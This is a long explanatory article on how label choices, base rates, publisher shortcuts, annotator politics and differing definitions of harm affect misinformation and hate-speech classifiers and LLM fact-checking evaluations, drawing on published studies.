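The share of claims labelled true is 52.7% if "half true" counts as true and 32.9% if it counts as false. A classifier that perfectly reproduced one set of labels would score about 80% when tested against the other, and all its errors would be on claims whose PolitiFact rating hadn't changed.

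A dataset that merges fact-checkers' ratings into two labels can reasonably put "half true" on either side. PolitiFact uses that rating for statements that are partly accurate but leave out important details or take things out of context. A platform that wants to add context to misleading posts has good reason to label these statements as misinformation. If it plans to delete whatever the classifier flags, the same choice will lead it to delete a lot of partly accurate speech. This becomes a problem when an engineer uses a two-label dataset without knowing which purpose the person who merged the ratings had in mind.

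### How the share of true claims changes a prediction

The proportion of true claims in the training data, known as the base rate, also affects how a classifier treats new claims. Suppose a claim has wording that is three times as common among true claims as among false ones. By Bayes' rule, this evidence multiplies the odds that the claim is true by three:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × 3.

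The base rate sets the odds that a claim is true before the evidence is considered. If a quarter of the training claims are true, those odds are 1 to 3, and the evidence triples them to 3 to 3, a probability of 50%. The next table repeats this calculation for several sets of real verdicts.

| Training labels | Share labelled true | Probability after the evidence | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, 2007–2024, "half true" counted as true | 52.7% | 77% | True |
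| PolitiFact, 2007–2024, "half true" counted as false | 32.9% | 60% | True |
| Snopes, as used for DeClarE | 26.8% | 52% | True |
| PolitiFact, 2021 only, "half true" not counted as true | 10% | 25% | False |

The first two rows use data from Sahitaj and colleagues, and the Snopes row is based on 1,164 true claims out of 4,341. The last row comes from *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022), which found that less than 10% of the claims PolitiFact checked in 2021 were true or mostly true, so the 25% is an upper limit. The same claim with the same evidence passes under three sets of labels and fails under the fourth.

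The example assumes that the evidence is equally strong in every dataset, that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, that the engineer hasn't rebalanced the classes, and that the cutoff is 50%. Real datasets will break the first assumption to some degree, because fact-checkers who select different claims also change which words are associated with true claims.

These base rates depend on which claims fact-checkers and researchers select, so they don't measure how honest people are. PolitiFact increasingly selected false claims after 2016, according to Glockner and colleagues. Sahitaj and colleagues dropped social media posts and other claims without a named public figure behind them, because PolitiFact had rated most of those false. This removed 5,639 of their 23,495 claims and raised the share of true ones. Two engineers who filter the same archive differently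 could therefore train models that classify claims as false at quite different rates.

An engineer who knows the base rate where the classifier will operate can correct for this. If half the posts on a platform were true, the 25% in the last row would become 75%. But the base rate can't be worked out from fact-checkers' archives, so somebody would have to check a random sample of ordinary posts to estimate it.

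### Learning to recognise the publisher

When articles are labelled by their outlet's rating, a model can do well without assessing any claim. If every article from one site is labelled "reliable" and every article from another is labelled "fake", the model only has to tell the two sites apart, which it can do from their house style, usual topics or standard phrases.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines "Fake and Real News", a popular collection on which researchers have reported accuracies above 99%. Its 21,417 real articles all come from one news agency, while its 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A model that learned only the agency's style could score almost perfectly. It might then flag an accurate article from a local newspaper because the article isn't written in that style.

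Researchers can check whether a classifier has memorised publishers' labels by testing it on publishers that weren't in its training data. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021) reports that every model's accuracy fell by more than 10% when the training and test data had no sites in common. The models had been memorising which site had which label, but they presumably also learned something more general, since they kept some of their performance on new sites.

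An outlet's label may also be wrong for an individual article. Park, Mergerson and colleagues, in *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies*, started with 1,000 political articles from February 2018, half of them from outlets that NewsGuard rated as unreliable. A team with journalistic training checked the articles individually. The outlet's label matched the article's for 51% of the 662 articles compared. Cohen's kappa, calculated from their counts, is about 0.07, so the agreement was barely better than chance.

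| Outlet's label | Articles judged mostly true | Articles judged partly or mostly false |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 222 | 72 |
| Unreliable | 250 | 118 |

Park and colleagues faulted only 12 of 76 articles from Bipartisan Report, which was rated unreliable, but 32 of 79 from NewsBusters, which was rated reliable. Outlet labels probably work better on news in general than on this sample, because the team dropped politically neutral articles and pure opinion, and counted an article as false if it made even one major misleading claim. An unreliable rating can also be a fair warning about an outlet whose articles are mostly accurate, if its occasional fabrications do a lot of damage.

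Park and colleagues then trained a classifier on the article labels. It reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 87.9% in an earlier study that used the same method with outlet labels. Always choosing the more common class would score 73%, because 516 of the 706 articles in their final dataset are mostly true, though they give this baseline as 58.9%. The classifier had apparently learned almost nothing beyond the base rate, and much of the earlier study's accuracy may have come from recognising outlets.

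Park and colleagues report that the classifier was right about 81.5% of left-leaning articles and 65.9% of right-leaning ones, and they interpret this gap as bias. Calling every article true would produce nearly the same gap (80% and 64%), because the team had judged a larger share of the right-leaning articles false. Anyone who audits a classifier for political fairness should therefore check the base rates before attributing a gap to the model.

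### Which list of fake-news sites?

Researchers who rely on outlet labels have to choose among lists that differ a great deal. Bozarth, Saraf and Budak (2020), in *Higher Ground?*, compared five lists of fake-news sites that over 20 studies had used, some to build classifiers. The lists ranged from 175 to 1,183 sites. Only 5.7% of all the sites appeared on all five lists, and about half appeared on just one. The overlap overstates how much the lists independently agree, since one list combined five others and another borrowed heavily from existing ones.

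Bozarth and colleagues tested how much this matters by running the same analyses with each list on millions of tweets about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton from around the 2016 election. They also varied the list of mainstream sites, which made little difference.

| Question | How far the answer depended on the list |
|---|---|
| What share of shared news links led to fake-news sites? | From under 3% to over 40% |
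| Did that share rise during the general election campaign? | It rose with every list |
| Did it rise after a scandal? | It rose with some lists and fell with others |
| Did fake-news sites give more of their coverage to Clinton's emails than mainstream sites did? | Yes with every list |

Sites that mix accurate and inaccurate material, which pose the same problem as "half true" claims, caused most of the variation in the first row. They were far more popular than outright fabricators, so including them had a large effect. Without them, the range narrowed to between 1.3% and 20.1%.

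The stable results are encouraging for researchers studying what unreliable sites write about. The choice of list matters more for classifiers because they have to label individual articles, including those from sites like Common Dreams that some raters accept and others reject.

### How the EUvsDisinfo dataset chose its trustworthy articles

EUvsDisinfo, the EU's database of pro-Kremlin messages, lists only material its analysts object to, but a classifier also needs examples of trustworthy articles. In *EUvsDisinfo*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024) took these from the database's rebuttals, which usually linked to other sources. They used the linked articles from news outlets as their "trustworthy" class. Their dataset contains 18,249 articles in 42 languages, 59% of them labelled disinformation.

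The researchers checked this method by examining 350 links from 30 rebuttals, and none led directly to disinformation. That is good evidence that the analysts weren't citing the stories they were debunking. But nobody fact-checked the cited articles individually, so the label "trustworthy" means that an EU analyst found an article useful for answering a pro-Kremlin claim.

A classifier could separate trustworthy articles from disinformation in several ways that have little to do with accuracy, and the simplest is by language. In the data Leite and colleagues used for their experiments, disinformation made up 6% of the English articles and 92% of the Russian ones. A classifier that labelled every English article trustworthy and every Russian article disinformation would be right about 93% of the time on those two languages.

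Leite and colleagues scored each language separately so that a model could not do well just by recognising the language. Their measure gives both classes equal weight, and always choosing the larger class scores about 0.49 on it. Their best model overall, a multilingual language model called mBERT, scored 0.89 in English and 0.83 in Russian, so it had learned more than which language a text was in.

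The classifier may still have learned to recognise publishers. Sputnik and RT, both Russian state outlets, supplied 27% of the disinformation, while Reuters, the BBC and *The Guardian* were the largest sources of trustworthy articles. Leite and colleagues balanced their test splits by language and class but not by publisher, so the same outlets could appear in both training and test data. Political stance is another possible shortcut, because the disinformation articles spread pro-Kremlin messages and the trustworthy articles helped to rebut them.

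Leite and colleagues state that pro-Western disinformation is outside the dataset's scope, so the classifier gets no examples of it. A false story that favours Ukraine or the EU would probably look more like the trustworthy class. This may not matter to a user who wants to find Russian state messaging, but it would be a serious fault in a product sold as a general disinformation detector.

*Automated multilingual detection of Pro-Kremlin propaganda in newspapers and Telegram posts* (2023) describes a dataset of 18,229 texts labelled only by source, with pro-Western narratives in one class and the Russian government's position in the other. A model trained on these texts learns which side an article takes. Because the classes are explicitly about stance, users are less likely to mistake its output for a judgement of whether the article is true.

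Researchers have since used the EU's labels to test language models. In *PCoT*, Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2025) collected about 400 newer English articles through EUvsDisinfo and adopted its judgements without further annotation. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026) uses both this collection and the one by Leite and colleagues as benchmarks. Modzelewski and colleagues also built MultiDis, a more labour-intensive alternative with nearly 2,000 articles. Two people judged each article without seeing the team's rating of its source, and a supervisor settled disagreements. Hiding the rating gives annotators a reason to read the article, though they might still recognise the source's writing style.

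### Labels that go out of date

Fact-checkers sometimes change a verdict after engineers have copied it as a label. In September 2020 PolitiFact gave its "pants on fire" rating to the virologist Li-Meng Yan's claim that the virus behind COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. The check relied partly on scientists who said the virus could not have been manipulated. In May 2021 PolitiFact removed the check from its database because more experts now disputed that assertion, and said it considered Yan's claim unsupported and in dispute. That same month, Facebook stopped deleting posts that called the virus man-made.

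PolitiFact changed its label from "false" to something closer to "unproven", without concluding that Yan was right. A two-class dataset usually has no "unproven" category, so correcting an old copy would mean deleting the example, since changing it to "true" would introduce a new error. The old label could also affect how a classifier treats related claims. A virus can escape from a laboratory without having been engineered, but a classifier that has learned to associate "virus" and "laboratory" with falsehood may treat the escape and engineering theories alike.

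Engineers can update a dataset and retrain the model, but researchers still use old datasets. The 2026 work on malicious intent also tests models on two datasets that other researchers published in 2020 and 2021, which contain COVID-19 posts and articles. Most verdicts from those years have probably held up, but confirming this requires comparing them with the fact-checkers' current pages, which is hard if the dataset doesn't include links.

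Labels for outlets also go out of date. *Yesterday's News* (2024) found sites that had changed owners while researchers were still collecting their articles, so one label covered the work of two different publishers. Bozarth and colleagues found that the maintainers of most lists rarely removed a site after adding it. By the time of their study, 69% of the sites on a list that PolitiFact had compiled with Facebook were no longer active. Publishers can abandon a flagged address and start again at a new one, so a classifier may learn to recognise sites that no longer exist.

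### Scoring language models against PolitiFact

Many researchers now ask a general-purpose language model for a verdict instead of training a classifier, then compare its answer with PolitiFact's. DeVerna and colleagues did this with 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. They gave each model a claim and the name of whoever made it, and asked for one of PolitiFact's six ratings or "not enough information".

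Standard models without web search scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 on macro F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives every rating equal weight. Built-in reasoning added little, and web search helped moderately. The models date from July 2024 to March 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what today's systems can do.

The results were much better when DeVerna and colleagues supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, with GPT-4o reaching 0.90. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the search usually found the article about the claim being tested, so the model mainly had to pick the right summary and copy its rating. This is useful for a chatbot that repeats existing fact-checks, and they recommend it for that purpose. It doesn't show that the model could assess a rumour nobody has checked yet.

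Glockner and colleagues had found a similar weakness in older systems, which relied on evidence that had leaked from fact-checking articles. They also examined how fact-checkers had refuted 75 false claims. Only 20 could be refuted with evidence that directly contradicted them. For 49, the fact-checkers first had to work out where the claim came from. For example, a rumour that vaccine makers would kill half a million sharks rested on the mistaken belief that COVID-19 vaccines contained squalene, an oil found in shark livers. Before the fact-check, nobody had a reason to publish an article denying that sharks were in danger.

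Sahitaj and colleagues tried to keep fact-checkers' verdicts out of the evidence when they tested Meta's Llama models. They let the models use web search results but excluded well-known American fact-checking sites and any snippet that mentioned PolitiFact or a fact-check. The evidence still helped, especially with larger models, but the models struggled with finer distinctions between ratings. Matching PolitiFact's rating in this test is better evidence of checking than matching it in a test that supplies the verdict, though the models may have seen some of PolitiFact's articles in training.

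A mismatch can mean that the model has its facts wrong, or that the model and PolitiFact agree on the facts but use the scale differently, as Snopes and PolitiFact did over congressional pay. In the six-way test, choosing "false" when PolitiFact chose "pants on fire" counts as an error, although PolitiFact distinguishes the two by whether the claim is ridiculous. Older results suggest that such differences matter a lot. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-3 matched PolitiFact on nearly 70% of claims when there were two categories, but on the six-point scale its accuracy ranged from 10% for "true" claims to 47% for "mostly true" ones.

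The models in the main test by DeVerna and colleagues received no dates, which can also cause mismatches with PolitiFact's labels when a claim's truth changes over time. They did receive the speaker's name, so some of their correct answers may reflect the speaker's reputation, as with LIAR. PolitiFact may also be wrong in some cases, or have made a judgement that a reasonable person could dispute.

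The same uncertainty applies to tests against other labellers. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) had a model assess articles from 300 websites without the sites' names, then predicted how Media Bias/Fact Check rated each site for factual reporting. Their system was right for 95% of the sites when it gave recent articles more weight. They set those weights with a fixed formula, partly because weights learned from the data might have reflected Media Bias/Fact Check's own habits. The system's final step still learned from Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, so it could have picked up those habits.

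Researchers could learn more from these tests by examining a random sample of mismatches by hand, as Lee and colleagues did with Snopes and PolitiFact. If most were factual errors, the model would need better evidence. If most were disputes over "half true" or "pants on fire", further training on PolitiFact's labels would raise the score mainly by teaching the model how PolitiFact uses its scale.

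## How do annotators' politics affect labels for hate speech and toxicity?

People who label posts as hateful or toxic often have only the post, perhaps a short definition, and their own sense of what is offensive, whereas fact-checkers can look up the figures behind a claim. Liberals and conservatives in the United States rate some posts differently, and classifiers trained on their labels reproduce part of the difference. The difference is large for some kinds of post and close to zero for others, so an average over a whole dataset can hide it.

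### Who finds which posts offensive?

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 American crowd workers to rate the same 15 posts. Five were hostile to Black people, five contained swearing but insulted no group, and five were harmless posts in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. The workers said how offensive and how racist they found each post, then answered questions about their politics and beliefs. Because everyone rated the same posts, differences in the text can't explain why workers' ratings differed.

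The table gives correlations between workers' traits and their average ratings. A positive number means workers with more of the trait tended to give higher ratings, and a dash means the researchers found no significant correlation.

| Worker's trait | Anti-Black posts: "racist" | Anti-Black posts: "offensive" | Swearing: "offensive" | Dialect: "racist" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More conservative | −0.44 | −0.37 | 0.17 | 0.08 (borderline) |
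| Stronger racist beliefs | −0.57 | −0.51 | – | 0.09 |
| Stronger support for free speech, even if offensive | −0.47 | −0.39 | – | – |
| Stronger belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | 0.45 | – | – |
| More traditional values | −0.24 | −0.21 | 0.25 | – |

Conservatives gave lower toxicity ratings to the anti-Black posts and higher ones to the posts with swearing. A project that uses a single "toxic" label for both kinds of post would therefore get fewer toxic labels on the first kind and more on the second from conservative annotators.

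The correlations with racist beliefs are the strongest, but the study's design partly produces them. Sap and colleagues used a questionnaire that measures resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality, and some of the posts express similar opinions. One reads, "Where is white history month? Why can't I have white pride day?" Someone who agrees with a post is unlikely to call it racist. Most workers found these posts offensive to some degree, with average ratings of 3.59 out of 5 among white workers and 3.85 among Black workers.

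A second experiment was closer to an ordinary labelling project. Sap and colleagues recruited 173 people to rate 571 posts from existing datasets. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. People with stronger racist beliefs again gave the anti-Black posts lower ratings, but political leaning was no longer significantly linked to those ratings. The dialect posts, unlike those in the first set, could include swearing and slurs. Conservatives rated them as more offensive and more racist, especially when they contained a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed.

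The second experiment doesn't refute the first, because it had fewer participants and measured each belief with a single question. Both make a real link harder to detect. But this study's evidence that conservatives give racist posts lower ratings comes mainly from five posts.

Both experiments asked annotators for their personal opinions. Röttger and colleagues found that detailed rules greatly reduced disagreement among annotators, so political gaps are probably smaller in projects that use such rules. However, the labels in those projects depend more on how the organisation defines hate.

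### Judging comments about one's own group

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) grouped American annotators by identity instead of politics. One pool was African American, another was LGBTQ, and a control pool was neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from news sites on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic".

Overall, the pools' ratings hardly differed. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.96 times the LGBTQ pool's and 0.99 times the African American pool's, though the second gap was small enough to be chance. Yet on about 12% of comments, the African American pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least a full point, and the share was almost the same for the LGBTQ pool. These differences went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out in the overall odds.

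Some of the 12% must be due to chance, because five people are a small sample. If individual ratings of a comment had a standard deviation of one point, two pools of five drawn from the same population would differ by at least one point on more than a tenth of comments. Comparing two control pools would show how much disagreement arises by chance, and therefore how much is related to identity.

Goyal and colleagues also found that 71% of the comments with a gap of at least a point mentioned identity, compared with about 49% of those on which the averages matched exactly. They recommend using annotators from the relevant group for comments that mention identity. However, they had chosen two-thirds of the dataset because it mentioned one of the two groups, so 71% is only slightly above what a random sample of the dataset would give. The comments with matching averages are more unusual, and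 probably include many bland ones that nobody would call toxic.

Individual examples make it more plausible that annotators' identities affect their labels. One sarcastic comment said that a suspect was "not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist". All five control annotators called it toxic, seemingly because they took it literally, but none of the African American annotators did. The two groups' labels were reversed for a comment complaining that a news story had left out that a killer was black and his victims white. Four of the five control annotators found "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but no LGBTQ annotator did. The researchers picked these examples from the 100 comments with the widest gaps, so they don't show how common such disagreement is.

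Politically committed annotators don't always flag more content. Waseem (2016) compared feminist and antiracist activists with ordinary crowd workers who labelled tweets for racism and sexism. Goyal and colleagues write that the crowd workers were more likely to "mislabel" content as racist or sexist. Calling those labels mistakes assumes that the activists' labels were correct. If the crowd workers' labels were the standard instead, the same disagreements would count as hate speech that the activists had missed.

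*Impact of Politically Biased Data on Hate Speech Classification* (Wich, Bauer and Groh, 2020) reports that classifiers trained on the activists' labels performed better, which suggests that those labels were at least more consistent. But consistent labels can still disadvantage a group. According to Goyal and colleagues, later researchers found that a classifier trained on expert labels flagged tweets associated with Black users as sexist at nearly twice the rate of tweets associated with white users.

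### What reaches the trained model

To test whether a model picks up its annotators' politics, researchers can train copies of it on the same text with different people's labels. *Hope vs. Hate* (Pofcher, Homan and colleagues, 2025) did this with 3,750 YouTube comments on LGBTQ news stories from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. One Republican, one Democrat and one independent labelled each comment as positive, negative or neutral towards LGBTQ people, or as irrelevant to them.

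The researchers then trained three copies of Meta's Llama 3 model, one on each political group's labels, and ran them on 50,000 new comments from each channel. All three were trained on the same comments, so any systematic difference between them comes from the labels. The table shows agreement as Cohen's kappa.

| Pair | People, on the labelled comments | Models, on unseen comments |
|---|---|---|
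| Democrats and independents | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Republicans and independents | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The Republican model is the outlier among the three, as the Republican annotators were. All three models agree with one another more than the annotators did. This would be expected if training averages out individual quirks and keeps the patterns that many annotators share, but the comparison is loose because the two columns cover different comments. The team's best classifier also classified most of the unseen comments as irrelevant to LGBTQ people.

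The experiment didn't measure how much two Republicans, or two Democrats, agree with each other. If agreement between two Republicans were only 0.42, most of the disagreement between the parties would be ordinary disagreement between individuals. Republicans may also have labelled less consistently, which would lower their agreement with everyone even if they had no distinct view.

The examples fit both possibilities. The Republican model labelled a comment attacking the ban on transgender soldiers "negative", while the other two models labelled it "positive". The Republican annotator also chose "negative" for a comment that thanked someone for their story and called the treatment of trans people "messed up". That annotator may have been judging the comment's tone instead of its attitude to trans people.

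Party seems to have mattered slightly more than sexual orientation. Of the 375 annotators, 98 said they were LGBTQ. Agreement between them and the others was 0.45, higher than agreement between Republicans and either of the other political groups.

Goyal and colleagues also trained one model on each pool's labels for the same comments. One test comment supported LGBT rights and objected to "the notion that gay marriage is a sin". The model trained on the control pool's labels gave it a toxicity score of 0.52, and the one trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels gave it 0.12. A platform with a cutoff of 0.5 would flag the comment if it used the first model but not the second.

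It is harder to say which pool produced the best model. The researchers measured how often each model scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech, the LGBTQ model scored 79%, the control model 75% and the African American model 71%. On a set of ordinary news comments, the order reversed, with the African American model at 91%, the control model at 90% and the LGBTQ model at 87%. Annotators labelled the test sets too, so a high score partly reflects how much they agreed with the model's annotators.

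In *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020) trained classifiers on labels from different demographic groups. According to a summary by Wich and colleagues, annotators' age, education and first language made a difference to the classifiers, but the researchers couldn't confirm an effect of gender.

Outsiders who can't retrain a commercial classifier can still compare its scores with different people's ratings. Sap and colleagues did this with Google's Perspective API. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. They conclude that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of such posts in much the same way as the first group. The evidence is weak because both correlations are low and the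 difference between them narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). A correlation also shows only whether Perspective and the raters rank posts in a similar order, so it can't establish that Perspective's scores are too low. Sap and colleagues call this part of their work a pilot study.

### Changing the posts instead of the labels

Wich and colleagues studied how political bias in training data affects a classifier. They had no dataset labelled by people of different political views, so they simulated the bias by changing the posts used to train the classifier. They took 15,567 German tweets that annotators had labelled offensive or not offensive, kept the 5,147 offensive ones, and replaced the rest with tweets from a left-wing network, a right-wing network or a politically neutral sample, matched by topic. They counted all the new tweets as inoffensive without having anyone label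 them, assuming that members of each network would have reported anything that broke its norms.

The neutral classifiers reached an average F1 score of 84.8%, the left-wing ones 83.1% and the right-wing ones 78.7%. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that were offensive with the share of offensive tweets that were flagged. The right-wing data may have lowered the score because many of the offensive tweets also came from the right, so the classifier would have had to separate two sets of tweets with similar vocabulary. Wich and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and don't conclude that right-wing bias does more damage.

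One offensive tweet used the word "Gutmenschen", a sneering term for do-gooders that is common on the German right. The left-wing and neutral classifiers rated it 54% and 53% likely to be offensive, but the right-wing one rated it 9%. The left-wing classifier wrongly flagged a harmless tweet saying that Angela Merkel would have been gone long ago if Germans could elect their chancellor directly. It rated that tweet 96% likely to be offensive, compared with 35% from the neutral classifier and 10% from the right-wing one.

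No annotator caused those errors, though they resemble the effects of partisan labelling. A team with politically balanced annotators could produce the same errors if it collected its harmless examples from one side's accounts.

### How much do group traits explain?

In the first experiment by Sap and colleagues, political leaning accounts for 19% of the variation between workers in how racist they found the anti-Black posts, 3% in how offensive they found the swearing, and less than 1% in how racist they found the dialect posts. These percentages are squared correlations. Political leaning would usually account for less than 19% of the variation in single labels, because the 19% is based on each worker's average rating of five similar posts, and averaging removes some of the randomness.

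In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed four datasets of offensive, toxic or hateful language. Their statistical model accounts for how strict each annotator is and gives each post its own baseline. A trait such as age therefore shows an effect only if it explains differences between annotators beyond ordinary individual variation. In two of the datasets, no trait had a clear effect by itself.

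They also repeated an earlier analysis of one of these datasets, POPQUORN, in which 262 people gave 13,036 offensiveness ratings. The earlier model did not account for how strictly each person rated, so it treated each person's roughly 50 ratings almost as if they came from 50 people. This made group differences look more certain than they were.

| Estimated difference on a five-point scale | Without individual strictness | With individual strictness |
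|---|---|---|
| Black annotators, compared with the reference group | 0.18 (standard error 0.04) | 0.19 (standard error 0.16) |
| Aged 60–64, compared with the reference group | 0.20 (standard error 0.05) | 0.19 (standard error 0.18) |

The estimates barely moved, but the standard errors more than tripled, and no group difference remained statistically significant. With only 262 people, the dataset is too small to show whether the groups differ. The second estimate for Black annotators, for example, is compatible with anything from about 0.13 points lower to 0.50 points higher.

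The growth in the standard errors also gives a rough idea of how much individuals matter. If each person gives *m* ratings and a share ρ of the remaining variation lies between people, ignoring this makes the squared standard error of a group difference too small by a factor of about

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Here *m* is about 50 and the squared standard errors grew almost 13-fold, so ρ is about 0.24. This means that, after allowing for the posts and the demographic traits, roughly a quarter of the remaining variation comes from some annotators being stricter than others.

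That reanalysis covered gender, race, age and education, but not politics. Measuring Hate Speech, the other dataset in which no single trait had a clear effect, did include political ideology. Ideology mattered in combination with age. Older conservatives gave lower hate ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. An analysis of ideology or age alone could miss both patterns.

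Researchers who test hundreds of such combinations can easily find some by accident, even with the method Maurer and colleagues used, which shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero. One apparent link between being Hindu and giving low ratings seems to have arisen because Hindu annotators happened to receive certain posts. When the researchers split the annotators of a third dataset into two similar halves, only about half the effects appeared in both. This may be why other researchers disagree about whether demographic information helps predict an individual annotator's labels.

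### Why small average gaps can still change labels

An annotator trait can explain little of the variation in a dataset and still determine how some posts are labelled. Suppose two groups flag 90 out of 100 posts at the same rate, and group A is 50 percentage points more likely than group B to flag the other 10. The average gap is 5 points. If group B is instead 50 points more likely to flag five of those 10 posts, the average gap is zero. Something similar may have happened in the study by Goyal and colleagues, and it would happen in a dataset that mixed racist posts with swearing.

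The mix of annotators matters for those 10 posts. For example, members of group A might flag one of them with a probability of 80%, and members of group B with a probability of 30%. The label is the majority vote of annotators drawn at random from the pool.

| Share of A and B in the pool | Chance that one annotator flags the post | Chance that a majority of 3 flags it | Chance that a majority of 101 flags it |
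|---|---|---|---|
| 50% A, 50% B | 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55% | 57% | 84% |
| 20% A, 80% B | 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40% | 35% | 2% |

The most likely label changes from "toxic" to "not toxic", although nobody in either group has changed their mind. Hiring more annotators makes the label more stable but also more dependent on the make-up of the pool. A classifier trained on many posts like this one, each labelled by three people, would learn to give them a toxicity score of about 57% with the first pool and 35% with the second. With a cutoff of 50%, it would flag such posts only if it was trained on the first pool's labels.

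For the majority to flip in a large pool, the two groups must fall on opposite sides of 50%. If group B flagged the post 60% of the time instead of 30%, either pool would probably label it toxic. Most posts in a typical dataset are probably either toxic enough that most people in both groups would flag them or so harmless that hardly anyone in either group would. A developer could therefore replace the whole pool and see little change in overall accuracy, even though the classifier now treated a few politically sensitive subjects very differently.

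Merging labels can also remove contested items from the training data, as it did with some of NVIDIA's preference pairs. Pofcher and colleagues left 11.3% of their comments out of the merged dataset because each of the three annotators had chosen a different label.

Annotator pools are often politically unbalanced. Sap and colleagues screened crowd workers for political diversity, but 59% of the 641 in the group were still liberal and 29% conservative. They also note that the creators of some hate speech datasets deliberately chose annotators with liberal views. That can be reasonable for a team that wants its labels to reflect a particular understanding of racism, but anyone who reuses the labels also adopts that choice.

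## How does one organisation's definition of harm spread to other models?

Developers reuse definitions and finished classifiers as well as labels. Google wrote a definition of toxicity for newspaper comment sections, trained a classifier to apply it and offered the classifier free of charge as the Perspective API. Other developers labelled their own data with its scores, and within a few years the definition was influencing chatbots whose makers had never read it. The same could happen with the tools that now screen chatbots.

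### How much do definitions of hate speech differ?

*Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (Korre, Muti and colleagues, 2024) collected 493 definitions, and three annotators marked which elements each one contained, such as race, religion or an intent to humiliate.

| Source | Definitions | Five most common elements |
|---|---|---|
| Platform policies | 278 | Disability, ethnicity, gender, nationality, race |
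| Laws | 116 | Race, religion, hate, nationality, ethnicity |
| Wikipedia | 49 | Religion, gender, sexual orientation, race, disability |
| Research papers | 29 | Gender, religion, sexual orientation, ethnicity, race |
| Dictionaries | 21 | Attack, gender, sexual orientation, religion, hate |

Gender is in the top five for every type of source except laws. A classifier built on a typical research definition would therefore flag abuse of women that many countries' hate speech laws don't mention. The total of 493 overstates the variety, because the platform policies come from only nine companies and are mostly the same texts in different languages.

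Researchers often borrow their definitions. Of 30 research papers, 17 took theirs from other papers, laws or platform policies. One team labelled tweets in Levantine Arabic using a definition from an encyclopedia of the American constitution. That definition covers gender and sexual orientation, whereas in the laws that Korre and colleagues compared, Syria's definition covers only race, and Jordan's covers race, ethnicity and religion. The team may have preferred the broader definition, but someone who downloads a dataset of "Levantine hate speech" is unlikely to expect an American definition.

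The wording of a definition doesn't fully determine how a model applies it. Korre and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3 several definitions and asked it to classify 500 posts from the social network Gab, half of which human annotators had labelled hateful. Their counts imply that the model flagged at most 56 posts under the American definition and at least 190 under Israeli or Syrian law. The American definition produced the fewest flags even though it protects the most groups and, read literally, should have produced more. They conclude that the models relied more on their training than on the definition in the prompt. Llama 3 is an old, small model, and newer ones may follow a definition more closely.

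Some research datasets use a platform's rules as their standard. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), 36 annotators labelled tweets according to Twitter's hateful conduct policy at the time of collection. This makes sense for a study of moderation. But as *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) points out, platforms write such policies to enforce rules quickly and protect their reputations, so the policies aren't a theory of hate speech.

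A label can change when the standard changes, even if nobody made a mistake. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), researchers wanted to show platform moderators posts that earlier annotators had labelled under an academic codebook. Platforms also forbid threats against people outside protected groups, so the researchers checked the "not hateful" posts by hand and relabelled such threats as violations.

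### Two definitions of antisemitism

The Jerusalem Declaration and the working definition from the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA) were written for different purposes. *Annotating Antisemitic Online Content* (2019) quotes an account that traces the IHRA text to police officers and international agencies who wanted help recognising antisemitism. Dayan (2026) writes in *A General Framework for Defining Antisemitism* that the Jerusalem Declaration is narrower to protect free expression. It sets out a category of critical statements that are not antisemitic in themselves.

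Researchers could measure how much the choice of definition matters by labelling the same posts under each one, but they have more often chosen one definition or avoided the disputed cases. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) starts from the IHRA definition and divides it into 26 subcategories. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) also uses the IHRA text.

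Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, tested models on reports from the Anti-Defamation League and from AMCHA, a non-profit group that tracks antisemitism on campuses. The researchers left out incidents that fell only under AMCHA's anti-Israel categories, such as demonising Israel or supporting boycotts of it, and kept types of incident that both definitions treat as antisemitic. Supporters of either definition can therefore accept the test, but a model could score well on it and still follow one definition in every disputed case.

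The amount of detail in a definition also affects what models flag. In *You Frame It*, Soemer and Mihaljević (2026) gave four language models different descriptions of antisemitism. When given a detailed list of its forms, the models found more of the posts that experts considered antisemitic, but a larger share of the posts they flagged were false alarms.

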